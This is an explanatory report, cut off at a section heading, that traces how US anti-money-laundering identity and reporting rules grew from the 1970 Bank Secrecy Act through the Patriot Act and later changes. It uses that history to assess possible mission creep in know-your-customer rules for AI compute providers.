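# How Anti-Money-Laundering Identity Checks Expanded, and What That Predicts for Cloud Computing Customers

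## What are customer identity rules, and what would count as mission creep?

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are laws that make private businesses identify their customers, keep records about them and report activity that may involve criminal money. The United States started with banks, in a 1970 statute known as the Bank Secrecy Act, and most countries now have similar rules. A business that must follow them is called an obliged business. Its main duty, called "know your customer" (KYC), is to establish who a customer is and what the account is for, both before it opens the account and while it serves the customer. Governments have extended these duties to new businesses and new purposes, and some now apply them, or propose to apply them, to companies that rent out computing power for AI.

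Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look like honest income. A drug dealer cannot easily buy a house with a suitcase of cash, so the dealer moves the money through shops, accounts or other people's names to hide where it came from and who controls it. Lawmakers gave banks the job of watching for laundering because most large sums eventually pass through a bank.

### One customer, from the counter to the database

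Suppose a caterer named Dana wants to open an account at an American bank. Before the account opens, the bank must get her name, date of birth, street address and an identification number. An American must give a taxpayer number, but a foreigner can give a passport number instead. The bank then has to verify her answers, either from a document such as a driver's license or by other means, such as comparing them with a credit bureau's file. It must also check whether she is on any government list of suspected terrorists that the Treasury has designated for this purpose. The bank's written procedure for all this is its customer identification program (CIP). The minimum contents are listed in *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The bank keeps Dana's details until five years after she closes the account.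 It may explain its questions to her with a stock notice that gives two reasons for them, fighting the funding of terrorism and fighting money laundering.

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that writes AML rules and holds the reports that businesses file, has told banks in joint guidance with other regulators that an identity check alone does not satisfy the law. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists the further steps: the bank assesses the risk each customer poses, examines the riskier ones more closely, and keeps monitoring them all. A caterer who takes a lot of cash may well be rated riskier than a salaried schoolteacher. If Dana later opens an account for her catering company, the bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, regardless of whose name is on the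 papers.

Now suppose a summer festival pays her in cash and she deposits $12,000 in one day. The bank files a currency transaction report (CTR), which US law requires for cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, even if nobody suspects anything. Over the next few weeks she makes three more deposits of $9,500 each. She may simply have earned those amounts, or she may have split up a larger sum to stay under the reporting threshold, which bankers call structuring.

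At this point the bank has to consider filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the government about a customer. The regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies once the sums reach $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. It also applies if a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. So the bank doesn't need to identify a particular crime. It may also voluntarily report anything it believes is relevant to a possible violation of any law.

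The bank normally has 30 days to file. Its staff may ask Dana where the cash came from, but they may not tell her that they have reported her. Regulators confirmed in September 2026 that such questions are lawful, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Dana cannot sue the bank over the report, because federal law protects banks that file. A cautious compliance officer files because the bank risks a penalty if it misses a required report, and an unnecessary one takes only staff time.

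Dana's reports go to FinCEN, whose *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs that year, from a pool of about 335,000 registered filers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2020 that some law enforcement agencies search the collection directly, while others have to ask FinCEN for individual reports. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool. Users ran more than 63.9 million searches that year, including those by federal agencies that query the data through their own systems.

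An investigator looking into one of Dana's suppliers might run one of those searches on her. Searches like this, made during an existing case, are more typical than a SAR starting a case by itself. According to FinCEN, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched the data in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened had begun with a report from the database. Dana may have done nothing except cater a festival, and she will probably never learn that anyone searched for her.

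### Why anyone wants this for computing power

Compute is the processing power and equipment that AI developers need to train and run their models. Few developers can afford to own enough, so they rent it, often as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processing, storage and networking on which customers run software they choose. Egan and Heim pointed out that in 2023 no rule required American providers to verify who was renting their advanced AI hardware. They argued for compute KYC, or know-your-customer rules that make these providers identify their customers and, in some versions, report on them. Their case is partly practical, because nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a provider can cut off a rented one at any moment and already meters each customer's use for billing. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, found three aims in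 that year's US proposal: to stop foreign hackers from working out of American data centers, to stop Chinese firms from renting chips that export controls kept them from buying, and to see who was training AI systems powerful enough to raise safety and security concerns. Some compute KYC rules are now in force, and others are still proposals. Egan and Heim recommended KYC partly because it would make a "flexible foundation" for further regulation, but that flexibility worries people who have watched the banking rules grow.

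### A definition that could turn out to be wrong

Mission creep occurs when a power grows beyond the purposes, people or uses that its creators cited to justify it. Writers on privacy more often call this "function creep". *Function creep and privacy*, a publication from the Dutch justice ministry's research center, applies the term both to adding new functions to a system intended for other purposes and to linking data from one system to another with a different function. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, goes further. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so creep is their normal way of operating and should be expected.

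That may be right, but it is hard to test. If every database is bound to acquire new uses, each new use confirms the theory and nothing could refute it. A testable version needs a baseline, which should be the reasons lawmakers and officials gave when they created the power. The bank's notice to Dana fairly summarizes the baseline for the identity check, which is fighting terrorism and money laundering. The baseline for the reports is much wider. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) cites the statute's current purpose clause, which covers criminal, tax and regulatory investigations as well as intelligence work against terrorism. A tax investigator who looks up Dana's deposits is therefore using the data as Congress intended, even though Dana might not expect it.

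From its baseline a regime can grow in five directions:

1. the purposes it serves
2. the businesses it obliges
3. the people and information it covers
4. the agencies and uses it allows
5. the penalties for breaking it

Growth in the range of businesses covered is the easiest kind to see. GAO notes that the Bank Secrecy Act's definition of a "financial institution" includes insurance companies, dealers in precious metals and people who handle real-estate closings. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN fined a large bank, a casino and a unit of Brink's, the armored-truck company.

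A rule can come to cover more people and information without any change to its text. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Keeping the threshold at $10,000, and so covering deposits as small as Dana's, has been a choice of sorts, because Congress knew about the drift when it ordered a review of the threshold in its 2020 AML law.

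For agencies and uses, we track who may see the data and what they may do with it. Banks can share customer information with one another when they suspect laundering or fraud, and in June 2026 the Treasury told them they could do so faster and for more reasons (Associated Press, *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown*, ABC News, 2026).

Penalties matter because, without them, businesses can ignore a duty for years. Egan and Heim recount that regulators barely enforced the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in filings. FinCEN's penalties totaled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

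### Who decided?

Growth in any of these directions can be a chosen expansion, which a legislature debates and votes for, or unvoted reuse, in which officials put existing data or powers to a new use without going back to the legislature. Both are mission creep, but they call for different responses. Opponents who lose the public debate over a chosen expansion can try to win the next one. Unvoted reuse gives them no vote to contest, but careful drafting might prevent it, for example with a clause that limits who may search the records and for what purpose, though no clause can stop a later legislature from voting for more.

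Agency regulations are hard to classify as either Congress's choice or unvoted reuse. A rule that Congress told an agency to write is Congress's choice. If an agency applies an old statute to a purpose outside its baseline, that is unvoted reuse, though a milder form when the agency publishes a draft and invites comments.

The immigration measures of 2026, for which Congress passed no new statute, show how this sorting works. In his May 19 executive order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026), President Trump told the Treasury to warn banks about customers without work authorization and about their employers, and to propose rules that would preserve banks' authority to ask about immigration status where other signs of risk warrant it. In June the Treasury added possible undocumented workers to the reasons for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), as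 ABC News reported. FinCEN proposed the regulation in November, with comments open until January 19, 2027.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the advisory by saying it "does not ask banks to become immigration officers". He is partly right, because the order discusses payroll tax evasion, labor trafficking and shell companies at length. These are ordinary subjects for AML work, and banks could already volunteer a report on a possible breach of any law. Nicholas Anthony of the libertarian Cato Institute answered that the administration was trying to get "as close to the line as possible". Bessent's defense is weakened by the order's other rationale, which is that immigrants without legal status are a credit risk because they could lose their wages if deported. A borrower's ability to repay a car loan has nothing to do with terrorism or laundering. This expands the rules' purpose without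 a vote, though the administration did it openly.

The same November proposal would also shrink the regime. Banks would no longer have to collect a company's ownership details again each time the company opens another account. *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, welcomes the change as the end of a chore with little value. Because the proposal would expand the regime in some ways and shrink it in others, neither "bigger" nor "smaller" fully describes its effect.

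### What would count against the thesis

This report tests the claim that identity rules, once in place, keep growing beyond the reasons given for them. Evidence against it would include a repeal, a threshold that did not change, a rule that officials let expire under a sunset clause, or a court ruling that stopped a use.

In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from a duty to report their owners to the government, which was the nearest thing to a repeal that year. This was a large retreat, but FinCEN made it by regulation, and the act behind the duty still applies to some foreign companies. A later administration could therefore try to restore the duty for American companies.

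In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reported. The plan had been pending for six years and would also have covered cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The withdrawal is evidence against the thesis, although inflation reduces the real value of the $3,000 threshold, as it did with the $10,000 one. Raising the old thresholds would be stronger evidence, and Bessent said in September that the Treasury was considering it, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

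An expiry date is weak evidence of restraint if officials keep renewing the rule. Under a temporary FinCEN order, money-transfer and similar businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. FinCEN reissued the order in September 2026, to run until March 1, 2027. However, the new order is narrower than the one it replaced. Morrison Foerster notes that FinCEN dropped the California and Arizona counties and cut coverage in Texas and New Mexico from whole counties to particular zip codes.

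Court rulings matter most when the judge forbids the use itself. If the judge objects only to the agency's procedure, the agency can often fix the procedure and do the same thing again.

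## Why did the United States make banks keep records, and why did the courts allow it?

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in October 1970, mainly because Americans were hiding money in countries whose banks would not share information with American investigators. Tax was already a main concern in the 1970 record, while drugs were a minor one and terrorism did not come up. Popular histories often start later, with the drug war of the 1980s, and treat terrorism as the next step and tax as a late addition.

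### Secret accounts and missing microfilm

The House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Bank Records and Foreign Transactions* (1970) gives the fullest account of the reasons. Officials from the Justice Department, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Defense Department and other agencies had told the committee that Americans used secret foreign accounts to evade income tax, get around limits on buying shares with borrowed money, take over companies anonymously, steal from defense and aid budgets, and bank black-market profits from Vietnam. They said organized crime used the accounts too. The committee was especially angry about tax evasion, because a Swiss account normally required a large deposit, so only the wealthy could cheat this way. Time's *The Scandal of Secret Swiss Bank Accounts* reported that officials conservatively estimated the possible loss at hundreds of millions of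 dollars a year. It also described the Nixon administration's "belated blessing" for the bill, which was the work of the committee's chairman, Wright Patman.

Narcotics came up only in passing, next to illegal gambling and skimming. However, *Bank Secrecy* (Blaut, 1975) listed narcotics first among the illegal proceeds that had been flowing abroad, ahead of securities fraud and tax evasion.

The bill grew before it passed. Patman told the House that his committee had set out to deal with foreign accounts, but that the Justice Department then pointed out that some large American banks had stopped microfilming the checks customers wrote, and investigators were losing evidence. So the bill also required American banks to copy checks and keep proof of who held each account. In its report, the committee headed the identity clause "Know Your Customer" and described it as only a minimum standard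 for what most banks already did to protect themselves.

The Act's purpose clause covered "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings" in 1970, so tax inspectors were among the intended users of the records from the start. But a purpose this broad is a poor baseline for measuring later expansion, because it covers almost any government inquiry.

The committee gave assurances that investigators would get the records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. It also said that customers would sign the reports on their own large cash transactions, because secret reporting raised questions of privacy and "simple fairness". It refused to let the Treasury demand whatever records it thought likely to be useful, calling that an abdication of legislative responsibility.

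Two of these assurances were gone by 1972. The final Act largely left the Treasury to decide which records were useful enough to keep. The Treasury then required only the bank to report large cash transactions. The customer did not have to sign the report, and the bank did not have to tell her about it. Congress had arguably allowed this, since the Senate committee had read the same clause as letting the Treasury choose who would report. The promise about legal process lasted longer and became the central issue in the lawsuits.

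### The bankers' lawsuit

In June 1972, Security National Bank, the California Bankers Association, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several individual depositors sued in federal court in California. They mainly argued that a bank copying checks on government orders was acting as a government agent, and so was seizing its customers' papers in breach of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A three-judge court upheld the requirements to keep records and report foreign transactions. It struck down the requirement to report domestic cash transactions, because the Act's wording would have let the Treasury demand details of nearly every payment in the country.

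The Supreme Court upheld both the record-keeping and reporting requirements by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), which FindLaw reproduces. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that making a bank keep records of transactions to which it was a party does not in itself give the government any information, because investigators would still need legal process to see them. On domestic reports, he said the lower court should have judged the Treasury's rules rather than the Act alone, since the Act penalized nobody until the Treasury issued rules. Those rules covered only cash transactions above $10,000, which he thought was a reasonable requirement for banks.

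The customers' claims were harder, and the Court mostly avoided deciding them. None of the depositors had alleged making a cash transaction above $10,000, so none had standing, the personal injury a person needs in order to sue. The ACLU feared that its bank records would expose its members and donors, but the government had not yet asked for those records, so the Court called the claim premature. The Court added in a footnote that these holdings did not imply that a customer who met these requirements would win. It had approved the cash reports without deciding whether they violated the rights of the people named in them.

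The six-justice majority depended on the votes of Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, who joined it with a warning. Powell wrote for both that "a significant extension" of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. He was also troubled that officials could see the reports without going to a judge.

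The dissenters thought the law already went too far. Justice William Douglas wrote that "in a sense a person is defined by the checks he writes" and asked whether the government might next want reports from bookstores, hardware stores and drugstores. Justice William Brennan objected to how much power Congress had given the Treasury. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the idea that a bank's copying of records was separate from the government's access to them. He argued that the seizure took place when the bank made the copy, because a Justice Department official had told senators in 1972 that the FBI saw bank records without legal process "with some degree of frequency". He predicted that customers would be told their claims were premature, and later that they were too late.

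### A whiskey still and the third-party doctrine

In January 1973, firefighters at a burning warehouse rented by Mitch Miller in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to Miller's two banks, which showed them his microfilmed records and gave them copies without telling him. Prosecutors used copies of his checks at trial, and a jury convicted him. An appeals court reversed the conviction because a prosecutor's office, rather than a court, had filled in the subpoenas, and because, in the court's view, the government had got around the Fourth Amendment by first making banks copy everything and then obtaining the copies.

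By seven votes to two, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976) restored the government's win on this point. Its reasoning is the core of what lawyers now call the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a business. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Fourth Amendment protects a person only where the government intrudes on something in which he has a legitimate expectation of privacy.
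2. Miller neither owned nor held the records. They were the banks' own business records.
3. The original checks and deposit slips were no more private than the copies. A check is a commercial instrument, and Miller had voluntarily given the information to the bank, where employees saw it in the course of their work.
4. Anyone who reveals his affairs to another person takes the risk that this person will tell the government, even if he expected confidence and shared the information for a limited purpose.
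5. The Bank Secrecy Act's order to keep the records changes none of this. Even if the banks had acted purely as government agents, Miller would have had no claim.
6. Miller therefore had no Fourth Amendment interest to defend, and could not object even to a defective subpoena.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which the Court took from cases about informers and undercover agents. But a man who confides in a criminal associate chooses his listener, and hardly anyone chooses to have a bank in that sense. The California Supreme Court had pointed out in *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), a case with similar facts, that nobody can take part in modern economic life without an account, and that bank records taken together amount to "a virtual current biography". It held unanimously, under the state's nearly identical constitutional clause, that customers do expect privacy in their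 statements. Brennan quoted the ruling at length in his dissent.

The third step also has a weakness. The Court supported it by saying that Congress had assumed, when it passed the Act, that bank records carried no legitimate expectation of privacy. But in 1970 the House committee had written that the identity records "would, of course, be confidential", and had praised banks for keeping such information to themselves.

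Powell wrote the *Miller* opinion and tried to preserve his earlier warning by noting that the case involved narrow subpoenas, not a wide-ranging inquiry at officials' discretion. That left a little room for a future challenge to mass reporting. But a customer with no protected interest in her records would struggle to bring one. Marshall remarked that the Court had, "not surprisingly", found that Miller's claim came too late.

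### Congress gives some of it back

Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which gave bank customers some of the privacy protection that the Court had said the Constitution did not provide. Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* (2021), a federal agency that wants a person's bank records needs the customer's consent, an administrative subpoena, a court subpoena, a search warrant or a formal written request. To use a subpoena or written request, the agency must have reason to believe that the records are relevant to a legitimate inquiry. It must also send the customer a copy of the subpoena or request and explain how to object. The customer then has ten days from delivery, or fourteen from mailing, to ask a court to block it. A judge can let the agency delay the notice, for example if it might cause a suspect to flee or destroy evidence.

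This is real protection that Miller never had, but much government access to bank records falls outside the Act. It binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't restrict a county sheriff. It protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people, but not companies. It doesn't apply to bank supervisors doing their jobs, or to disclosures under the tax code's own procedures. Counsel Stack's *Special procedures* lists a further exception for agencies engaged in foreign intelligence and for certain protective purposes. Grand jury subpoenas, which the agents took to Miller's banks, are largely exempt as well.

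The most relevant exception in the 1978 Act covers any information that a federal law or rule requires a bank to report, including CTRs and, later, SARs. The customer gets no notice of these reports and no chance to object. The Act therefore slows down investigators who ask a bank for information, but doesn't protect information the bank has already had to report.

Congress deliberately began weakening the Act's protections at once, though few depositors probably noticed. The original version required banks to inform all customers of their new rights, but Congress repealed that duty on March 7, 1979, three days before the law took effect. In 1986 Congress allowed banks to give the government a customer's name and the nature of the suspected offense "notwithstanding any constitution, law, or regulation of any State", and barred the customer from suing over it. The amendment overrode state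 protections, such as the one in *Burrows*, for that kind of disclosure.

### What *Carpenter* left alone

The doctrine went almost unchallenged at the Supreme Court for four decades. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of location data on a man suspected of robbing stores around Detroit. The data came from his phone companies, so under *Miller* he had no claim. But the Court ruled for him, five to four, and held that the government generally needs a warrant for such data. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that phones log their owners' movements automatically, that people can hardly live without a phone, and that the resulting record is far more revealing than a set of bank checks.

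Roberts also wrote that the decision was narrow and left *Miller* in force. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, saw no difference between phone location records and bank records. He argued that bank and credit card records reveal as much about a person's life as a rough map of where their phone has been. Justice Neil Gorsuch also dissented, but he thought that the third-party doctrine itself was wrong and that customers might keep a property right in records they entrust to a company.

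Kennedy's comparison could support protecting bank records as easily as leaving location data unprotected. Litigants have used it to argue for protecting bank records, but they have so far lost the leading appeals. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that a customer's records at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, were like the bank records in *Miller* and unlike phone location data. The appeals court in Boston reached the same result in 2024 in a suit by James Harper, one of more than 14,000 Coinbase customers whose records the IRS had collected with a single summons. The Supreme Court declined to hear Harper's appeal in June 2025. Under *Carpenter*, some records are too revealing and too unavoidable for the old rule to apply. A future court could extend that reasoning to bank records, but it has not yet changed anything for bank customers.

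### Ten thousand dollars, then and now

The Court approved the cash reports in 1974 partly because they covered only "abnormally large transactions", but $10,000 in cash was worth more then than it is now.

The $10,000 figure is older than the Act. A footnote in *Shultz* traces it to Treasury rules of 1945, which told banks to report cash dealings of that amount or more, and smaller ones in large bills. The Treasury had issued those rules under wartime and emergency powers, including the Trading with the Enemy Act, and kept them after the war because investigators found the reports valuable. In 1970 Congress, among other things, gave this existing practice what the House committee called "a clear statutory basis". The regime repeatedly grew in this order, with officials acting first under an old power and a legislature voting afterwards.

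By the consumer price index, $10,000 in 1945 was worth about $23,000 in 1972, so the threshold had already lost more than half its value when the Treasury wrote it into the new rules. Since then it has lost much more:

| Starting point | What $10,000 then would be in 2025 prices |
|---|---|
| 1945, first Treasury rule | about $179,000 |
| 1972, Bank Secrecy Act rule | about $77,000 |

A $10,000 deposit in 2025 had the buying power of about $1,300 in 1972. If the Treasury had proposed a $1,300 threshold in 1974, Powell would presumably have had to consider whether it was the "significant extension" he had warned of. Inflation lowered the threshold just as far in real terms, but without a proposal or a vote, so customers had no single decision to challenge.

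Representative Barry Loudermilk and Senator John Kennedy introduced bills in 2025 that would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The new threshold would still be well under half of the 1972 value in today's dollars. The indexing may matter more than the new figure, since it would stop inflation from steadily lowering the threshold's real value.

### From ignored duty to separate crime

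For the first fifteen years, the threshold had less effect than it could have because many banks did not file reports. GAO's *Implementation of Bank Secrecy Act's Reporting Requirements* (1981) found that federal investigators made little use of the reports and that nobody could be sure how well banks were complying. By then, drugs were becoming a main concern. The Reagan Library's *Administration positions on bills proposing amendments of the Bank Secrecy Act*, a White House memo from the early 1980s, discusses proposals to amend the Act to strengthen drug enforcement and seize traffickers' cash before it left the country.

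The Bank of Boston case ended this neglect. In February 1985 the bank pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks. The fine was only $500,000, but the case drew wide publicity. The bank had also exempted two real-estate companies controlled by a local Mafia family from cash reports, though the exemption was meant for established businesses that regularly handled cash. Other banks went back through their files, and some came forward with failures of their own.

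Congress made money laundering a federal crime in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, part of that year's Anti-Drug Abuse Act. Until then, federal law had required reports that could expose laundering but had not made laundering itself a crime. The 1986 Act also required bank regulators to make banks set up compliance procedures. Drug trafficking prompted the law, but the new offense also covered the proceeds of many other crimes. The common explanation that Congress was responding to drugs fits the 1986 Act much better than the 1970 law.

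The Act also dealt with a gap that Patman had partly foreseen. During the 1970 debate over exempting small checks from copying, he warned that criminals might adopt "the $499.99 check as their standard monetary instrument". Cash depositors did the equivalent with deposits of $9,900. Because the Treasury's rules placed the reporting duty on the bank and not the customer, the federal appeals court in Boston held in 1985 that a customer who had split his transactions had committed no crime. Some other courts disagreed. In October 1986 Congress made splitting transactions to avoid reports, known as structuring, a separate offense. The Patriot Act of 2001 extended that offense to additional kinds of reports and records, though some secondary accounts mistakenly say it created the crime.

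If Dana kept her three deposits at $9,500 so that the bank would not file a report, she committed the felony of structuring, even if she earned the money legally and paid tax on it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the offense in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf had gone from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino debt. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew this was illegal, not just that he wanted to avoid the reports. Congress removed that requirement within the year, and could do so by ordinary legislation because the Court had interpreted a statute rather than the Constitution.

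In 2019, after news reports that the IRS had emptied small businesses' accounts based only on deposit patterns, Congress barred the agency from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding some other crime. It is still a felony to structure legally earned money.

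## How did the 2001 attacks turn bank record-keeping into universal identity checks?

The 1970 law required banks to keep proof of who held each account, but no federal rule specified how to check a new customer's identity. Bank regulators proposed much stricter duties in December 1998 and withdrew them the following March under heavy public criticism. Within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress wrote some of the same duties into law and extended them well beyond banks.

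### The rule that the public rejected

Four federal agencies proposed nearly identical "Know Your Customer" rules on December 7, 1998. One of them was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Its version would have required a bank to:

1. establish each customer's identity
2. find out where the customer's money came from
3. work out which transactions would be normal for that customer
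4. watch the account for anything that did not fit
5. report whatever it found suspicious

Banks already had the last of these duties. Since April 1996 they had filed SARs on, among other things, transactions that were unusual for the customer, which a bank can hardly spot without some idea of the customer's normal activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* points out that many banks also had informal procedures for getting to know their customers. The proposed rules would have added formal procedures that examiners could inspect.

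The FDIC presented its rule as guidance to help banks comply with existing law, but only 105 of the 254,394 comments it received were in favor, according to its withdrawal notice, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). Most comments came from private citizens who called the rule an invasion of privacy. Some doubted that it would catch launderers, or that the FDIC had the authority to issue it. All the banks that commented also opposed it. They objected to the cost and to the distraction from preparing their computers for the year 2000, and warned that customers would leave for financial firms the rule did not cover.

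The Federal Reserve received more than 17,000 further comments, again overwhelmingly hostile. "The public has spoken very loudly and clearly," said the FDIC's chairwoman, Donna Tanoue, in a newspaper report archived by the Media Awareness Project as *FDIC Leader Ready To Forgo Proposed Rules*. By then the Senate had also criticized the proposed rules. The four agencies jointly announced on March 23, 1999, that they were withdrawing them, in a statement on the website of the OCC (1999), the Treasury office that supervises national banks.

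This defeat is good evidence that identity rules don't always grow. But it stopped only the regulators, and Congress could still settle the doubts about legal authority by passing a statute. It could also answer the banks' complaint about competitors by giving those competitors the same duties.

### From attack to statute in 45 days

The Senate passed its anti-terrorism bill on October 11, 2001, and the House passed a similar one the next day (Congressional Research Service, *Terrorism*). The Senate then approved a merged bill by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 26 as the USA PATRIOT Act. The law firm Reed Smith (2001) told its banking clients that Congress had rushed the Act through without the usual committee hearings and joint conference.

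Title III of the Act contains more than forty sections of AML provisions. Most of its ideas predated the attacks. *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001*, a Congressional Research Service report from December 2001, explains that each of the last several Congresses had examined the money-laundering laws, but that there was "insufficient support for any legislation" until September 11.

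The attacks changed lawmakers' votes, although they were a poor argument for identity checks. The 9/11 Commission later found that the hijackers had opened American bank accounts in their own names, using their passports, so a check at the counter would probably have let them through. The better argument was that reliable names help investigators trace money afterwards.

Congress did not revive the whole of the 1998 rule. Its five duties came back at different times and in different strengths:

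| Duty proposed in 1998 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Section 326 of the 2001 Act, for people opening new accounts |
| Ask where the money came from | Section 312, for foreigners' private banking accounts of $1 million or more |
| Work out normal transactions | A looser version in a 2016 FinCEN rule |
| Monitor the account | The same 2016 rule |
| Report suspicious transactions | Already law for banks; the 2001 Act extended it to all securities brokers |

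The crisis revived the identity check almost immediately, less than three years after the public had rejected it. Ordinary depositors still have no general duty to explain where their money came from, arguably the most intrusive question in the proposal. Monitoring returned through a slow regulatory process that began a decade after the attacks. A crisis seems to help a proposal most when it is already written and lacks only votes, though this is only one case.

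### Section 326: the check at the counter

Section 326 ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. The Treasury and the bank regulators published the rule on May 9, 2003, and gave banks until October 1 to comply, according to the compliance vendor Zyphe. Dana went through the customer identification program (CIP) required by this rule when she opened her account.

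The bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows a customer's true identity, but it doesn't have to prove it. It must have a written procedure for cases where it can't form that belief, covering when it will refuse the account, when the customer may use the account while checks continue, when it will close the account, and when it will file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank must keep its notes on how it verified the customer's details, such as the number of the driver's license it checked, for five years after making them, and it must keep the details themselves for longer.

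People who already had accounts in 2003 did not have to go through the identity check if their bank reasonably believed it knew who they were. The check therefore gradually became close to universal as people changed banks or opened their first accounts.

Officials are now re-examining the rule. The White House order of May 2026 gave the Treasury and the bank regulators 180 days to consider stricter identification programs, and singled out the identity cards that foreign consulates issue to their countries' citizens. In June, Sanneh (2026) reported in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* that the order had not led regulators to make banks verify citizenship, but that banks, especially small ones, were unsure what examiners would expect. That same month, in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), FinCEN and four other regulators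 proposed a CIP for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

### Section 314: one name, thousands of banks

Suppose an investigator believes that Dana's fish supplier is laundering money but doesn't know where he banks. Section 314(a) lets the investigator ask nearly every bank in the country about him at once. According to a FinCEN fact sheet (2025), the investigator's agency certifies that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing, and FinCEN reviews the request. Every two weeks, FinCEN posts the approved names, with addresses and other identifying details, on a secure website.

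Each institution then has two weeks to search for accounts that the supplier has held in the past 12 months, and for transactions outside any account in the past six months. It replies only if it finds a match. A match is only a lead, and the investigator still needs a subpoena or other legal process to get the supplier's account statements.

One request can reach more than 14,000 institutions, according to an earlier FinCEN fact sheet. FinCEN suspended the first version of the system because of logistical problems, then restarted it, sending requests in batches every two weeks and giving banks twice as long to answer. State and local police and law enforcement agencies in the European Union can also use the system.

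Terrorism was never the subject of most requests. According to FinCEN's 2005 fact sheet, 155 of the 424 requests made from February 2003 to August 2005 concerned terrorism, or 37%. By September 2025 the total was 886 of 8,125, which means that terrorism accounted for 731 of the 7,701 requests made after August 2005, or less than 10%. The requests from the first two and a half years led to 1,054 grand jury subpoenas, 77 arrests and ten convictions, though some of those cases were presumably still open at the time.

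The rest of the requests come under money laundering, a very wide category. FinCEN has given arms trafficking, fatal migrant smuggling and cigarette smuggling as examples. But the system has stayed small, handling roughly 360 requests a year, whereas users of FinCEN's report database ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. The certification and the review probably account for much of that difference.

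Section 314(b) lets banks voluntarily share customer information with one another. A bank is protected from lawsuits over the sharing if it notifies FinCEN that it is taking part, checks that the other institution has also notified FinCEN, shares only for a permitted purpose and keeps the information confidential. About 6,100 institutions take part, according to Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, another vendor's guide.

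FinCEN widened this program in June 2026 with a new fact sheet. Banks may now share information in real time, and the information no longer has to relate to a particular customer of the receiving bank. The fact sheet also does not limit the types of personal data that banks may share, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*.

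FinCEN's fact sheet also treats suspected fraud as a permitted purpose for sharing information. Daniel Stipano, a former senior OCC official, told American Banker in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the statute protects sharing about money laundering, not fraud, and that no court has ruled on FinCEN's reading. FinCEN can reasonably answer that a fraudster who moves his takings is usually laundering them as well. But if Stipano is right, officials have added a purpose that Congress did not vote for, and banks that relied on the fact sheet could be unprotected.

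### Section 311: cutting off a foreign bank

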